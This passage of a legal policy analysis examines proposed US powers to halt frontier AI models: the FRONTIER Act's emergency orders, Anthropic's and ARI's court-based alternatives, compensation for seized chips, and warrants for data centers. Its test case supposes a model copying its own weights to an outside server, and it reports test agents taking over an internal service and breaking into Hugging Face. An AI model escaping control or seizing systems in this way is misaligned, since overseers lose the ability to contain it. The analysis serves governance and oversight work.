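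A wait of up to 40 days might be open to a constitutional objection under *Barry v. Barchi*, the harness-racing case, although the FRONTIER Act requires a decision before the order ends and a developer can shorten the wait by applying immediately. Strip-mine operators, by comparison, can get an answer to a request for temporary relief within five days.

A final order requires a full written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them first, though nothing requires it to publish any. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement.

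The secretary could renew a final order every 90 days, as often as necessary, by making a new finding on current facts. The Energy Department's repeated orders to the Campbell plant show that such a limit may do little to restrain an official.

The rules on ending an order early are stronger. The secretary must lift it, fully or partly, once the developer meets the stated criteria or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply at any time, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. After one refusal, the secretary can summarily reject another application unless it is based mainly on new facts.

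Notices of every order, including provisional ones, would go to the Senate and House commerce committees and both judiciary committees, with a classified annex if necessary. The secretary must notify the committees within seven days of an order ending, and must report on the use of the power at least every six months. The secretary must also publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions, but not provisional orders.

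### When a court could step in

No court may review or block a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. After that, the developer can challenge both orders in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court may ever consider whether the provisional order was lawful.

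Such an order could idle 100,000 chips for 45 days, which would cost $216 million at the assumed price. A secretary who wanted to delay one company's new model until a rival's was out could issue a weak provisional order and let it expire. The exception for recurring disputes, which let the Campbell case proceed, would not help the company because Congress would have taken away the court's jurisdiction.

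The bill preserves some constitutional claims, but only against section 8 itself or "the structure or authority of the Secretary" under the act. A developer could argue that the hearing procedure violates due process. It is less clear whether a developer could argue that the secretary had used a valid power to punish it for criticizing the government. Anthropic won that kind of claim in August over other measures. A judge might interpret the exception broadly, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants a law to bar constitutional claims.

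There is a reasonable case for some delay in judicial review. In the first few days the evidence would be incomplete, and a judge who mistakenly lifted a suspension might allow the release of a model that nobody could recover. NRC hearing officers cannot stay immediate suspensions either. But this argument does not justify denying a developer a ruling after the order has lapsed, when a decision against the government would endanger no one.

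Even after a final order, temporary relief would be hard to get. The bill lets the court stay a final order only if it determines that the order is unlawful, whereas a challenger normally has to persuade a judge that it will probably win. Judge Nichols used that easier test when he blocked the TikTok ban nine days after the company sued.

The bill would also bar a developer that disobeys a final order from challenging the order's validity as a defense. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a similar rule for wartime price controls, even in criminal trials, because merchants could challenge the regulations in a separate court. An executive prosecuted for violating a lapsed provisional order would have had no such court, so *Yakus* would offer the government much less support.

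### The exclusivity clause

Only section 8 would allow a federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such limits unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried to impose them without this authority.

This would rule out several of the improvised routes described in earlier sections. For example, the government could not use a Defense Production Act order to divert chips from a dangerous training run. A president who claimed an inherent constitutional power to halt the run would be in Justice Jackson's weakest category, because Congress would have forbidden the action.

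But the clause depends on the official's reason for acting. In the June letter to Anthropic, the commerce secretary cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The company could argue that the real concern was a jailbreak that might enable a cyber weapon, which meets the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The clause applies when that concern is a "substantial part" of the reason, so a court would have to examine officials' motives, and officials would have an incentive to record a different reason.

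Oddly, the clause also makes it easier for officials to act against a smaller danger. If they feared a $100 million loss, they could still use export controls, which have few procedural limits, because the danger would be too small for section 8, but if they feared a $5 billion loss, they would have to follow section 8's whole procedure.

The clause may also do little to stop informal pressure. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes a framework that the Trump administration uses to review new models. The framework is unpublished, so it is unclear which models it covers. The clause applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a developer's work, so it might cover a request to delay a release. But its main remedy is to make the action unenforceable, and a request is already unenforceable.

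The clause could even obstruct a legitimate investigation. If FBI agents with a warrant took the only copies of a model's checkpoints as evidence, the seizure would have the effect of limiting development. The developer might argue that the agents acted because of the same catastrophic risk, and that only the commerce secretary could act on it. The government would answer that it was collecting evidence of a crime. Because section 8 does not itself authorize the government to take custody of anything, Congress should expressly preserve search warrants and other lawful seizures.

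### The verifier's 72-hour referral

The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. This requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier could demand access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models used only internally.

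If the verifier determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours, for a possible emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier makes that determination, so a verifier that took three weeks to decide could still meet the deadline. The secretary does not have to act on the referral or respond to it.

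The incentives may also discourage verifiers from making referrals. A verifier that missed a danger would be immune from almost any lawsuit over the resulting catastrophe. That immunity would not clearly cover a suit by a client that lost weeks of training to a mistaken referral, and the client could also hire another verifier next time. The main counterweight is that Commerce must revoke the license of a verifier that approves inadequate safeguards.

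Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would also have to report critical safety incidents, including the theft or escape of model weights and any loss of control of a model. The report would be due within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI's staff discovered that test agents had taken over an internal software service. The bill does not define loss of control, but if this qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

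Section 8 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the largest developers would not need a verifier until at least a year after Commerce licensed the first one. In the meantime, the commerce secretary would depend heavily on what developers chose to disclose. Section 8 gives Commerce no power to subpoena records or inspect a data center, either before issuing an order or to check that a company is obeying one.

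### Reactions and prospects

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because it would have overridden too many state laws. The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act addresses this only when the danger is imminent.

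Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI has since called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Both were judging the whole bill, which overrides fewer state laws than the draft, so their praise is weak evidence of what they think of the emergency power.

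*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for creating the under secretary for AI security in a one-sentence definition and providing no general funding. The earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, Commerce's AI testing office. That money would matter in an emergency because the secretary would need people who could tell within hours whether a company's logs showed an escape or a false alarm.

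*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack and hoped a committee would take up the bill in September. That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Neither the committee nor the full House appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since.

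The Senate Commerce Committee was also planning to consider frontier AI legislation, according to ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that would require officials to go to court. Like the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before January 3. Democrats made large gains in November's elections, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight of AI next year. Trahan may therefore have more influence over the next version than Obernolte.

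### The test case under section 8

Section 8 has no revenue requirement and covers internal use, so it would apply even if the developer in the test case had never sold anything. The training run may not be large enough, however. After two months, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have performed about twice the required number of operations, but a cluster of 40,000 would still have performed too few. With the smaller cluster, the developer could dispute the secretary's authority unless it had built the model on an earlier frontier model.

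The secretary would also have to connect the copied weights to a possible disaster. A model that copies itself to an outside server is evading control, but officials would need a reason to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses. Tests showing that it could carry out serious cyberattacks would probably be enough for a preliminary determination. Officials might also argue that the leak itself could cost $1 billion, since the bill counts intangible property and the weights are valuable trade secrets. That argument is riskier because two months on 100,000 chips would have cost about $288 million at the assumed price, and officials would have to show that the weights were worth far more than that.

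If those conditions were met, the secretary could issue a provisional order the same day, without notice, to stop both the training run and the internal use. Officials should also give the cluster's owner a copy, because an owner who knew of the order and kept the job running could face the same penalties as the developer. If the developer refused to stop, the attorney general could ask the court in Washington for an injunction. The judge would have to grant one if the developer had violated the order or was about to.

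An emergency order would not reach the copy on the outside server, because the server's host is not acting in concert with the developer. The president could still use IEEPA to freeze that copy if a foreign national was renting the server, since the exclusivity clause restricts only actions that limit a developer's own work.

The developer would also keep its checkpoints. The secretary could forbid anyone to train or use the model until the company had moved the checkpoints to secure storage, but could not send officials to collect the drives. Unless a judge ordered an inspection as part of an injunction, the government would have to take the company's word that it had stopped using the checkpoints.

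## Proposals that require a court to act first or soon after

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to obey an emergency order for 45 days before it could challenge the order in court. Two other proposals would involve a judge much sooner. Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would let officials act immediately but require them to go to court within 72 hours. The Constitution would allow either approach, because under *Hodel* officials can act before a hearing in a real emergency, and Congress can set a stricter rule.

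### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

On June 10, 2026, two days before the export-control order, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) set out options for that authority. An agency would look for four violations: a missing report or evaluation, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, and a finding that the company's deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then pursue fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

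To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to sue for any remedy instead of acting on its own assessment of the risk. The framework suggested that when a catastrophe was imminent, a court could fast-track the lawsuit, or the agency could impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress took the stricter approach. Politico published the text on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let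 courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) adds that a single court in Washington would hear these cases and that its first order would last 45 days. The unfinished draft left penalty amounts blank or in brackets.

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check developers' models. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

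### Criticism and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a model alone. The objection is somewhat overstated, since Commerce would already have to prove an imminent risk of catastrophe, but a judge who was unsure about the risk might treat the one-sided instruction as a reason to refuse an order. Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model, because it would stop state courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

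Critics also doubt that Commerce would have the evidence it needed. Developers could pay their own evaluators, who would need no license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. But in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

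Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He thought the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to revise the wording on state laws, but offered only to continue the discussion about blocking models.

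Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, officials could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received in June instead of proving their case to a skeptical judge. An official in a hurry would probably send the letter, so the draft might not protect Anthropic from the same treatment again.

Anthropic's views have influence in Congress. Newsquawk (2026), citing the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with the company had put on hold a bill on advanced AI that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing.

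### ARI's 72-hour order and OpenAI's blueprint

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a statute that would let senior officials in named offices halt a model's development, internal use or release. They could also order specific fixes or recall a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm.

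At the assumed price, a 72-hour halt of 100,000 chips would cost a developer $14.4 million in computing time. That is the most the developer would lose to an order that officials did not defend, compared with $216 million for a 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. However, the blueprint does not set the length of the fixed period, and a long one would remove much of this advantage. A statute would also need to stop officials from reissuing the same order every three days.

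ARI's standard of proof, "substantial evidence," is easier to meet than it may sound. In administrative law, the term means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would not. If judges used that meaning, officials would have much more leeway than under Anthropic's draft.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would let nobody block a model, so it does not need a court. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend fixes, but the developer would decide. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) accepts that avoiding a single government censor has value. But she considers the design weakest for catastrophes, because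 a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo one. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses the deadline, instead of automatically allowing the release.

| Proposal | Who can first halt a model | When a court rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | There is no halt to review |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Before the halt |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior federal officials | Soon after the halt; the government must file within 72 hours |
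| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | After a final order, which may come as late as day 45 |

### Older laws that send officials to court

Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers products that present an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". To have such a product seized under this section, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must first sue the product, its maker or seller, or both. The court can then order a seizure, a recall, refunds or a public warning.

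In the best-known case, the government sued the five main distributors of all-terrain vehicles on December 30, 1987, many months after the commission had voted to seek a lawsuit. The companies had already negotiated a preliminary settlement, under which they stopped selling three-wheeled models, and they agreed to final terms in April 1988. Most of the delay came before any judge was involved, partly because the commission needed the Justice Department to bring the case. An AI statute could avoid that part of the delay by letting the agency's own lawyers file.

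Food and drug law is better suited to emergencies. The government files a complaint against the goods themselves, and marshals can seize them under a court warrant before the owner can respond. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a food supplement over misleading claims in a sales booklet. The maker had received no hearing first, but the Court held that a chance to contest the seizure in court afterwards was enough.

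The Food and Drug Administration can also hold suspect food where it is, without a court order, for up to 20 days, or 30 if the government needs the time to file a case. The owner can appeal to the agency, which must decide within five days. This is fairly close to ARI's plan, since in both, officials briefly keep things as they are and a court decides what happens next.

Workplace safety law, which Cimino cited, is closer to Anthropic's draft. If an inspector finds an imminent danger in a factory, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, which the court can issue without notice and which can last up to five days. The inspector cannot close the factory, whereas a mine inspector could close part of a mine.

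### How quickly a judge can act

A temporary restraining order is a short court order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hold a proper hearing. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can grant one after hearing only one side if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must explain why the other side should not get notice. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause, or for longer if the other side consents. The other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows.

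Courts can issue a restraining order within a day. On June 15, 1971, the Nixon administration asked a federal judge in New York to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and he issued a restraining order that day. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later. An AI statute should expressly allow restraining orders, so that nobody could argue that it allows only 45-day orders issued after a hearing.

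Judges can also work in secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers most applications for spying warrants without an opposing lawyer. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. One-sided applications are risky because the judge depends on the government to be candid. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

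### The case for and against prior approval

Mowshowitz rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace and chemical dangers because a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue later. He notes that the government already did this to Fable 5, but in an ad hoc way that he thinks damaged relations with allies.

His argument is strongest for a leak, because the weights could be gone within hours and even a same-day restraining order might come too late. If officials instead feared a release planned for the following week, they would have time to persuade a judge, and requiring them to do so would do the public little harm.

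Judges also know little about AI. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told them to defer most when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Anthropic's draft would do the opposite, which might be reasonable while Commerce has few experts of its own but would make less sense if Congress built up CAISI. A single court hearing these cases would at least gain experience, and it could appoint an independent expert to read a developer's logs.

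The need for secrecy is a weaker objection to court review, because a court can seal a filing that describes a working jailbreak. The developer's lawyers would still need to see enough of the filing to respond.

Requiring officials to go to court first helps mainly because they must put their evidence in writing and swear to it. An official with a political motive might not want to sign an affidavit, and a judge could reject a weak one before the company lost anything. But courts can disagree about abuse. Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, while Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a split appeals panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain.

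For a short suspension, ARI's sequence seems better. Officials can act against a leaking model without first writing a petition, and they must produce evidence within three days, which is soon enough to limit the damage from a bad order.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits are using existing law to ask a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. On November 12, 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the technology.

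California's unfair competition law lets courts forbid a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, which is broad enough to make the claim arguable. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. An advocacy group can sometimes meet that test by showing it diverted staff and resources to fight the practice. California judges can also decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a suit to halt frontier development at five companies could easily be one of them. Anthropic's October draft might end such suits, since it would bar state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

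### The test case in court

OpenAI's blueprint would not help officials, because CAISI would not evaluate the model until the developer wanted to release it. Anthropic's June framework would not help much either. It would require the developer to report the theft or escape of weights within 15 days, but an escape is not one of the four violations that would let the agency act.

Anthropic's October draft would cover the model itself. Its threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and even a cluster of 40,000 chips would pass that in about a week. Commerce could ask the court in Washington for a restraining order the same evening. Commerce would have to show that the copied model threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and the judge, who would not have to defer to Commerce, might want better proof than incomplete logs. Stanciuc describes a power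 to block a model's release or use. That should cover the internal use, but the developer could argue it did not cover the training run.

Going to court first would add less delay here than it seems, because the developer has already refused to stop. If it also defied an official's order, the government would have to seek an injunction anyway. A court could enforce its own order by holding the developer in contempt and fining it for every day it continued.

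ARI's plan would be faster if the cluster's owner were willing to obey. An official could order a halt to training and internal use within the hour, and if the statute let officials serve the order on the owner too, the owner could end the job without the developer's help. The plan covers runs *intended* to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a smaller cluster would not create a gap in coverage. The developer must also have spent $100 million on training in the past year, and two months on 40,000 chips would cost about $115 million at the assumed price.

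None of these proposals clearly covers the copy on the outside server, but the old food law suggests a way to reach it. If Congress made escaped weights subject to seizure, the government could file a case against the copy itself, and marshals could take it even from a host that had done nothing wrong. This would work only if the server was in the United States and officials could tell the judge where to find it.

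## Taking custody of chips and weights

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, wrote two model statutes, which are complete bills for lawmakers to copy. Both would let officials take possession of a developer's chips or weights. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act would give them that power. Officials who used a law like the Center's would have to follow the constitutional rules on compensation and searches, and then guard whatever they took.

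### The Center for AI Policy's model statutes

The Center for AI Policy published its first bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in the spring of 2024. The group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the government must be ready "to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency". The bill would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most capable models and split the emergency power between the president and the agency's administrator.

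The administrator could have halted frontier AI work without anyone's approval, but only for a limited time. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, a critical article by Neil Chilson, put the limit at six months. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the group, replied in his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Green-Lowe, who presumably knew his own bill, did not dispute that one official could stop the whole industry before then.

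The president could declare an emergency over a national security risk from AI for up to a year, and a longer one would need Congress, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the bill. A declaration would bring much stronger powers. Mowshowitz, Chilson and The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), which printed part of the list, describe powers to:

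- suspend permits, stop particular work on frontier AI, or impose a general moratorium
- require safety precautions
- "seize, sequester, or encrypt" model weights
- bar named people from using or physically approaching particular systems or hardware
- post guards, take full possession of sites and equipment, and destroy hardware and software

The agency could call on the FBI and federal marshals for help. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and did not take the steps within their power to comply would face 10 to 25 years in prison.

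The explicit list of powers is the bill's main legal strength, since courts applying the major questions doctrine look for clear authorization. But the list ends with a power to take "any other actions" that the administrator considers necessary against an imminent major security risk, and a judge would probably read that narrowly. The time limits also don't protect an owner if officials destroy the hardware on the first day.

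A company refused a permit could appeal to a board and then to court. Chilson objected that the bill shortened the time for appeals and tried to restrict how judges reviewed the agency's decisions. The owner of a seized cluster would need a much faster remedy than a permit applicant, such as the five-day answer that strip-mine operators can get.

Chilson called the emergency powers dictatorial. Mowshowitz also dislikes states of emergency, but he asked what else a president should do about an imminent danger. He thought it would be worse for officials to act anyway and call it something else, and the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic is a fair example of that.

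The group's second bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, kept emergency powers but was narrower. The group announced that the bill would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, and that its emergency procedures would include compensation for innocent parties (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Both changes look like responses to critics such as Chilson, who had complained that the 2024 bill would regulate even weather forecasting, though Green-Lowe said it exempted such models. The group still called the new version "relatively ambitious" (*Model Legislation*, 2025).

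Compensation is the more useful of these changes. An official who knows that a data center's owner will be paid has less reason to hesitate, and the owner has less reason to resist. But Congress would have to define "innocent", because a developer whose monitoring system raised a false alarm might also have done nothing wrong.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement of November 2025 would require much broader control over hardware, and not just in an emergency. Countries that signed would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Barnett and colleagues had already suggested tracking chip shipments and gathering computing power into a few registered data centers, because authorities can't inspect or shut down hardware they can't find. To carry out the agreement, Congress would have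 to make American owners move their chips. A cluster just under the 16-chip limit could still run a copied model of one terabyte, since fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total.

### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Whether an AI developer gets paid may depend on whether officials take possession of its property or only forbid an activity. Two mining cases from World War II show how much this distinction can matter.

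In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike. The companies' own managers kept running them, but in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court still held that the government had taken one company's mine and had to pay for losses it caused. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the War Production Board had closed in 1942, because the Board had only stopped the mines from operating and had never occupied them or taken their equipment.

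Suspending a training run resembles the gold mine order. Courts judge most restrictions on property by weighing their economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An AI developer would therefore struggle to get compensation for a 45-day halt, even an expensive one.

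Taking the chips would differ legally from halting a training run. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, so that the government could keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, which requires compensation, and that the Constitution protects personal property, such as raisins or a car, from physical seizure just as it protects land. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a limit on production might cost growers just as much without being a taking. In 2021 the Court added that the government may also owe compensation for temporary access to someone's property.

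The government does not always have to pay for property it destroys in an emergency. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army demolished oil companies' storage terminals to keep the enemy from using them. The government later paid the companies for fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government owed nothing for property destroyed out of military necessity. Courts have long applied a similar rule to houses that firefighters pull down to stop a fire from spreading.

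The government might owe nothing for destroying a server while model weights were being copied from it. It would have a much weaker case for holding 100,000 chips without compensation for a month after cutting the connection, because the emergency would be over. In *TrinCo Investment v. United States* (2013), a federal appeals court let a landowner sue over timber that the Forest Service had burned while fighting wildfires. The government had to show that an actual emergency had made the burning necessary, not just that there were fires.

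The *Caltex* rule also creates a bad incentive. If the government must pay to keep a company's property safe but can destroy it for free, an official with a tight budget has a reason to destroy it. A statute could remove that incentive by requiring the government to pay the owner in both cases.

The government might also avoid paying for the hardware by treating it as evidence. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held a wholesaler's drugs as evidence in a criminal case until the drugs expired. The wholesaler was not accused of anything, but an appeals court ruled that the government had not taken the drugs for "public use" and owed nothing. Chips and weights also lose value quickly. Congress should therefore write a right to payment into the statute rather than rely on the Constitution to protect the owner of a leased cluster.

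The owner of model weights can also lose their value without losing the file. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides registered. The agency could owe compensation if it disclosed data submitted under a promise of confidentiality or used that data to help a competitor. It owed nothing for data submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because Monsanto then knew how the agency might use it.

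Congress could likewise warn developers that officials may copy their weights in an emergency. The warning would help the government if the developer had submitted the weights to get a permit. The warning alone might not be enough, since the Court in *Horne* rejected the argument that growers had agreed to the program by choosing to sell raisins. Like selling raisins, training a model without a license isn't a special benefit from the government.

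### A 30-day example

Suppose officials hold a cluster of 100,000 chips for 30 days, and a court decides that this was a temporary taking. Compensation is usually the rent a willing tenant would have paid. The cluster could have supplied 72 million chip-hours, worth $144 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

The owner would ask for more. In 2025 CoreWeave's list price for a server with eight H100s was $49.24 an hour, or about $6.16 per chip. At that rate the bill for 100,000 chips would be $443 million. The government could answer, probably correctly, that nobody rents that many chips at the single-server price. A court would look first at the rent in the developer's lease.

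Some costs don't appear in the rent.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the whole cluster | 100,000 chips for 30 days at $2 an hour | $144 million |
| Part of that rent due only because officials closed the whole site | Other customers use 20,000 of the chips | $28.8 million |
| Each day needed to restart | The whole cluster sits idle | $4.8 million |
| Damage from removing the chips | 5 percent break, at $30,000 each | $150 million |

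If officials broke just one chip in 20 while carrying them out, they would owe more for the damage than for a month's rent.

The owner might also claim compensation for lost customers. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years during World War II, and the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that rent alone was not enough because the owner had also lost its customers. A cloud provider would make the same argument.

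Compensation might take years to arrive. Pewee Coal waited almost eight years after the seizure for the Supreme Court's decision. A large cloud provider could survive such a delay, but a company that had borrowed to buy its chips might miss its loan payments. A statute could require a first payment within 30 days, based on the lease, and let the courts decide the rest.

### Entering the building

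The Fourth Amendment generally requires officials to get a warrant before they search a business. A judge can approve a federal search warrant by telephone, so getting one need not take long. The owner doesn't have to be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court let police search a student newspaper's office for photographs of a crime its staff had not committed. Officials could therefore get a warrant to search a cluster whose owner had done nothing wrong, or the company hosting an outside server.

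An ordinary warrant requires probable cause to believe that the place contains evidence of a crime or other property that the law lets officers seize. That standard could be hard to meet, because a developer may have committed no crime when its model copied itself. Congress could instead authorize a civil warrant, which a judge would issue on evidence of danger. The Supreme Court has accepted similar warrants for building and workplace inspections since 1967.

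Officials can enter without a warrant if waiting would risk serious harm or the destruction of evidence. The exception covers only what the emergency requires. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters could enter a burning furniture store without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause, but that investigators who returned weeks later needed one. A transfer of weights should qualify as an emergency while it is under way, but might not a week after it ends.

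Officers can also secure a place while they wait for a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Court let police keep a man out of his home for about two hours while a colleague got a warrant, because he might otherwise have destroyed his marijuana. The same reasoning would let officials keep engineers away from the machines. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court said that police could seize a phone to keep someone from erasing it, but generally needed a warrant before looking through it. Officials who seized a drive in an emergency should likewise expect to need a warrant before searching it.

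Officials would also need to apply for a warrant promptly. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that police had waited too long by taking 21 days to seek a warrant for a hard drive they had already seized.

Congress might try to avoid warrants by authorizing routine inspections. The Supreme Court allows these in "closely regulated" industries if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections need to be warrantless to work, and the law limits when inspectors may come and what they may examine. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to put hotels in this category and said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

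AI data centers don't have a long history of regulation. However, when the Supreme Court approved warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it rejected the idea that only old industries could qualify for them, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new one that might. A licensing law with regular inspections would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but a law that let officials enter any building with GPUs would not.

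A drive that holds checkpoints will usually also hold training code and unpublished research. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, though not its weights. An order or warrant should therefore name the weights and the logs of their transfer, and exclude the rest of the company's research unless investigators can explain why they need it.

### Choosing what to take

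| Method | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the network | Stops more weights from leaving and keeps evidence intact | The run may continue inside the building |
| Cutting the power | Stops every job | Erases the machines' working memory and shuts out other customers |
| Sealing the site | Keeps staff away from the machines | Does not stop staff who can log in from elsewhere |
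| Removing the chips | Keeps the owner from restarting the cluster | Takes a long time and breaks equipment |
| Encrypting the weights in place | Makes that copy unusable without creating another | Does nothing about copies elsewhere |
| Copying the weights | Lets investigators examine the model | Creates another copy for someone to steal |
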